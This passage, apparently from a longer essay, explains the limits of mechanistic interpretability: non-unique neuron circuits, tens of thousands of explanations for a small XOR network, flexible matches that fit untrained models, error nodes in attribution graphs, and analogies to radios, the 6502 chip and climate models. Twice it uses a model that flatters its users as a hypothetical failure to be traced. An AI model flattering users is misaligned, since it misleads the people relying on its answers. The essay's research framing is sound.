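A water molecule absorbs the same wavelengths in every tube, but a neuron's effect on an answer depends on what the other neurons are doing at the time. A model can even use different parts for different examples of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that the sets of connections found on variants of the same task can have limited overlap, and that a set found on one variant can reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another.

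*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested this with two-step questions. In one, the model must work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with the ones they had when the model was asked only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". In three small models, this changed the preferred answer from the final one to the intermediate one in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never did. The chosen neurons also worked when Yavuz rephrased the same question, but had much weaker effects on other two-step questions.

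A second experiment found the opposite pattern in twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B. These neurons seemed to help with every question about capital cities, since setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent. But their values were nearly the same for every question, and replacing them with the values from another question changed almost nothing. Their effect was constant because they supplied a steady signal that the model depended on, and they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city.

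Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This has a simpler explanation than the case of the two smoke alarms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the model's preference by 1, and the right answer leads by 4. Any five neurons are then enough, and 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. If the right answer leads by 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. The data fit this explanation, since the neurons' effects were roughly additive and separate subsets were much more common when the lead was small. A researcher who reported only one of the subsets would still give the false impression that the others were unimportant.

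Networks also lack Tyndall's fourth advantage, because self-repair can change what the remaining parts do after an ablation.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Even a complete search may leave more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough to search completely. It had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and it learned XOR, a rule that gives 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

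There are several ways to calculate XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is. Méloux and colleagues wanted to know which method the network used and where. They tested every possible part of the network by running it alone, and 85 parts computed XOR perfectly. They could interpret the neurons in each of these parts as logical steps in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

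They also worked in the other direction, starting with two methods and looking for neurons that matched their steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the method and the matching neurons in the network, then checked whether the method and the network gave the same output. Both methods passed perfectly, in 159 different arrangements.

A network this small may exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a researcher has few chances to rule out an explanation. When the researchers trained networks on up to four rules at once, the number of explanations fell. But larger hidden layers made the problem worse. The median number of explanations of the first kind rose from 38 with two neurons to 910,000 with five. A part that can compute XOR on its own also may not be the part the whole network relies on, which researchers could test by removing it.

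Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control the network may find several explanations acceptable. A developer who wants to repair it can test explanations that place a step in different neurons by altering those neurons in the full network, because each explanation predicts a different result.

That test assumes the researcher limits how neurons may be matched to steps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a limit, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any method. In their experiments, a sufficiently flexible match made untrained language models appear to identify which of two people a sentence refers to. The match passed every test, although an untrained model cannot do the task.

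If every input leaves a different pattern of values in the network, a flexible enough match can recover the input from those values and calculate the right step itself. In the same way, someone with a long enough codebook can extract any message from any page of a newspaper, because the codebook supplies the message.

Allowing only linear matches, such as directions, prevents this, but a linear search would miss any properties that do not lie along directions. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Their results suggest running the same search on an untrained copy of the network as a control. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is not evidence of what that network has learned. They also found that simpler matches became sufficient as training progressed, so the flexibility a match needs may itself be informative.

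### What an attribution graph leaves out

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how a model reached one answer to one prompt. Its points are features and words from the prompt, and its lines show how strongly each point affects others. *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that introduced the version now in wide use, explains that the graph describes a "replacement model", in which researchers replace the original model's blocks of neurons with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them.

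The features do not reproduce the network's computation exactly, so the graph also includes *error nodes*, which supply the difference. The software library *circuit-tracer* calculates the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on the other features and on the answer. The error nodes make the totals correct for the prompt being analyzed, but nobody knows what they represent.

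Small errors at each step can together hide a large part of the calculation. Suppose the path from prompt to answer has three steps, and at each step 80 per cent of the influence comes from named features or words and 20 per cent from error nodes. Then only 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of the influence on the answer can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. The share that passes through error nodes differs between prompts, so a researcher who uses a graph to explain a failure should report the share for that failure.

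Arora and colleagues avoid error nodes by building graphs from neurons. They repeated an earlier study of questions that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city, and found small sets of neurons that represented the intermediate step, such as the state. Altering those neurons changed the answer. Their calculation holds fixed which tokens each attention head attends to, so it can show what a head carried from one token to another but not why the head attended to that token.

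With either kind of graph, as with attribution patching, a researcher still has to confirm the result by altering the real model.

### A radio and a microprocessor

Neuroscientists had similar difficulties long before researchers ablated language models. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that removing any of several resistors from a radio may make it howl. The resistors help keep the current right for the rest of the circuit, and the howl is how the remaining circuit behaves without them. It doesn't show that the resistors exist to suppress howling.

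In Gregory's example, removing the resistor does cause the howl, and putting it back stops it. The mistake is to name a part after what goes wrong without it. A researcher could make the same mistake by ablating an attention head, seeing the model start to flatter its users, and calling the head an "honesty head".

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still ran.

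Disabling 1,560 of the transistors stopped all three games, and disabling another 1,565 affected none of them. Disabling the other 385 affected one or two games. The chip's transistors carry out simple operations such as adding, and each game happens to depend on a different mixture of these. A researcher who found a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong when disabled could have announced the discovery of a "Donkey Kong transistor", but a fourth game might have needed the same transistor.

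The 1,560 essential transistors resemble a super weight, which a model needs for almost everything it writes. The game-specific transistors are more likely to mislead a researcher, because they pass the usual check that removing a part leaves other behaviour unchanged. That check was weak here because it covered only two other games. A stronger check would cover dozens of behaviours, including several that should depend on the same part if its proposed role is right.

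### The evidence for separate parts

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks in four groups: language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and computer code, reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people. They chose the groups because the human brain appears to handle each with a different network of regions.

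Each task used pairs of prompts with different correct answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Han and colleagues used attribution patching to rank the neurons for each task and kept the top 0.1 per cent, about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons per model. Then they ran the model on a different task, replaced those neurons' values with their values from the other prompt in the pair, and measured how far accuracy fell.

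| Task group used to choose the neurons | Fall in other tasks of the same group (points) | Fall in tasks of other groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

These differences are large, and all six models showed the same general pattern. The result for social reasoning was the weakest and was not statistically significant.

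However, the method makes the separation look cleaner than it is. As with any matched pair, the swap reveals only neurons whose values differ between the prompts. The two subtraction prompts have the same grammar, so swapping the values of grammar neurons would probably change little even if the model could not subtract without them.

Han and colleagues also tried ablation in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B. Swapping the language neurons had lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 19.6 points. Setting them to their averages lowered it by 6.2 points, and setting them to zero by 8.5. The effect on the other groups stayed below 1 point. The separation is therefore real in this model, but the damage within the language group is less than half of what the swap suggests.

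The boundary also becomes less sharp as more neurons are selected. With the top 5 per cent of neurons in the same model, accuracy fell by 43 points within a group and by about 17 points outside it. This suggests a specialised core surrounded by many neurons that serve several kinds of task.

Han and colleagues' results agree with Li and Subramani's finding that neurons are more specific than heads and blocks, and extend it to much larger models. They are good evidence that not every ability is spread evenly through a network. But grammar and arithmetic are broad abilities that a model uses constantly in training. A failure such as flattering users may have no specialised neurons and may instead come from several abilities working together, as Donkey Kong did on the chip.

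### What climate modellers can attribute

Climate scientists routinely trace errors to parts of a complex system. A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Clouds are too small to calculate this way, so modellers approximate them with formulas. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how scientists compare models from different research centres and can often identify one set of formulas as the likely source of an error.

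O'Loughlin and colleagues call this *component-level understanding*, as distinct from knowing only that a model performs well or which inputs affect its output. They argue that researchers who use AI in climate science should aim for it too, and should build networks with parts that make it possible. In one of their examples, researchers designed layers of a network to guarantee that its predictions conserve energy. If the predictions fail to conserve energy, the developers know to check those layers.

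O'Loughlin and colleagues grant that climate models have "fuzzy (rather than sharp) modularity". The parts affect one another while the model runs, so a scientist cannot test each separately and combine the results. The Madden–Julian oscillation, a region of storms that travels eastward around the tropics every month or two, is one of the patterns that are particularly hard to trace to one part.

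A climate model can also give the right answer because its errors cancel. Suppose its clouds reflect 5 watts per square metre too much sunlight, and its oceans absorb 5 watts per square metre too much. A scientist who corrects the clouds will make the model too warm and may wrongly blame the new cloud formulas. A developer who repairs one part of a language model could be misled in the same way if another part had been compensating for the fault.

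Climate modellers have an advantage here, because people wrote the cloud formulas for a stated purpose and can replace them with another set. But training produces the parts of a language model without labels or boundaries. O'Loughlin and colleagues' argument therefore applies better to networks that engineers have built in parts than to existing language models.

The real climate has feedbacks, which make it more like a neural network than like Tyndall's tube of gas. But carbon dioxide absorbs essentially the same wavelengths in the atmosphere as in a laboratory, apart from the known effects of pressure and temperature. Scientists can therefore measure the gas in a tube and use the result to calculate its effect in air that nobody has sampled. Researchers have found no comparably constant property of a neuron or an attention head, so they have to measure the component's effect again on each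 new kind of prompt.
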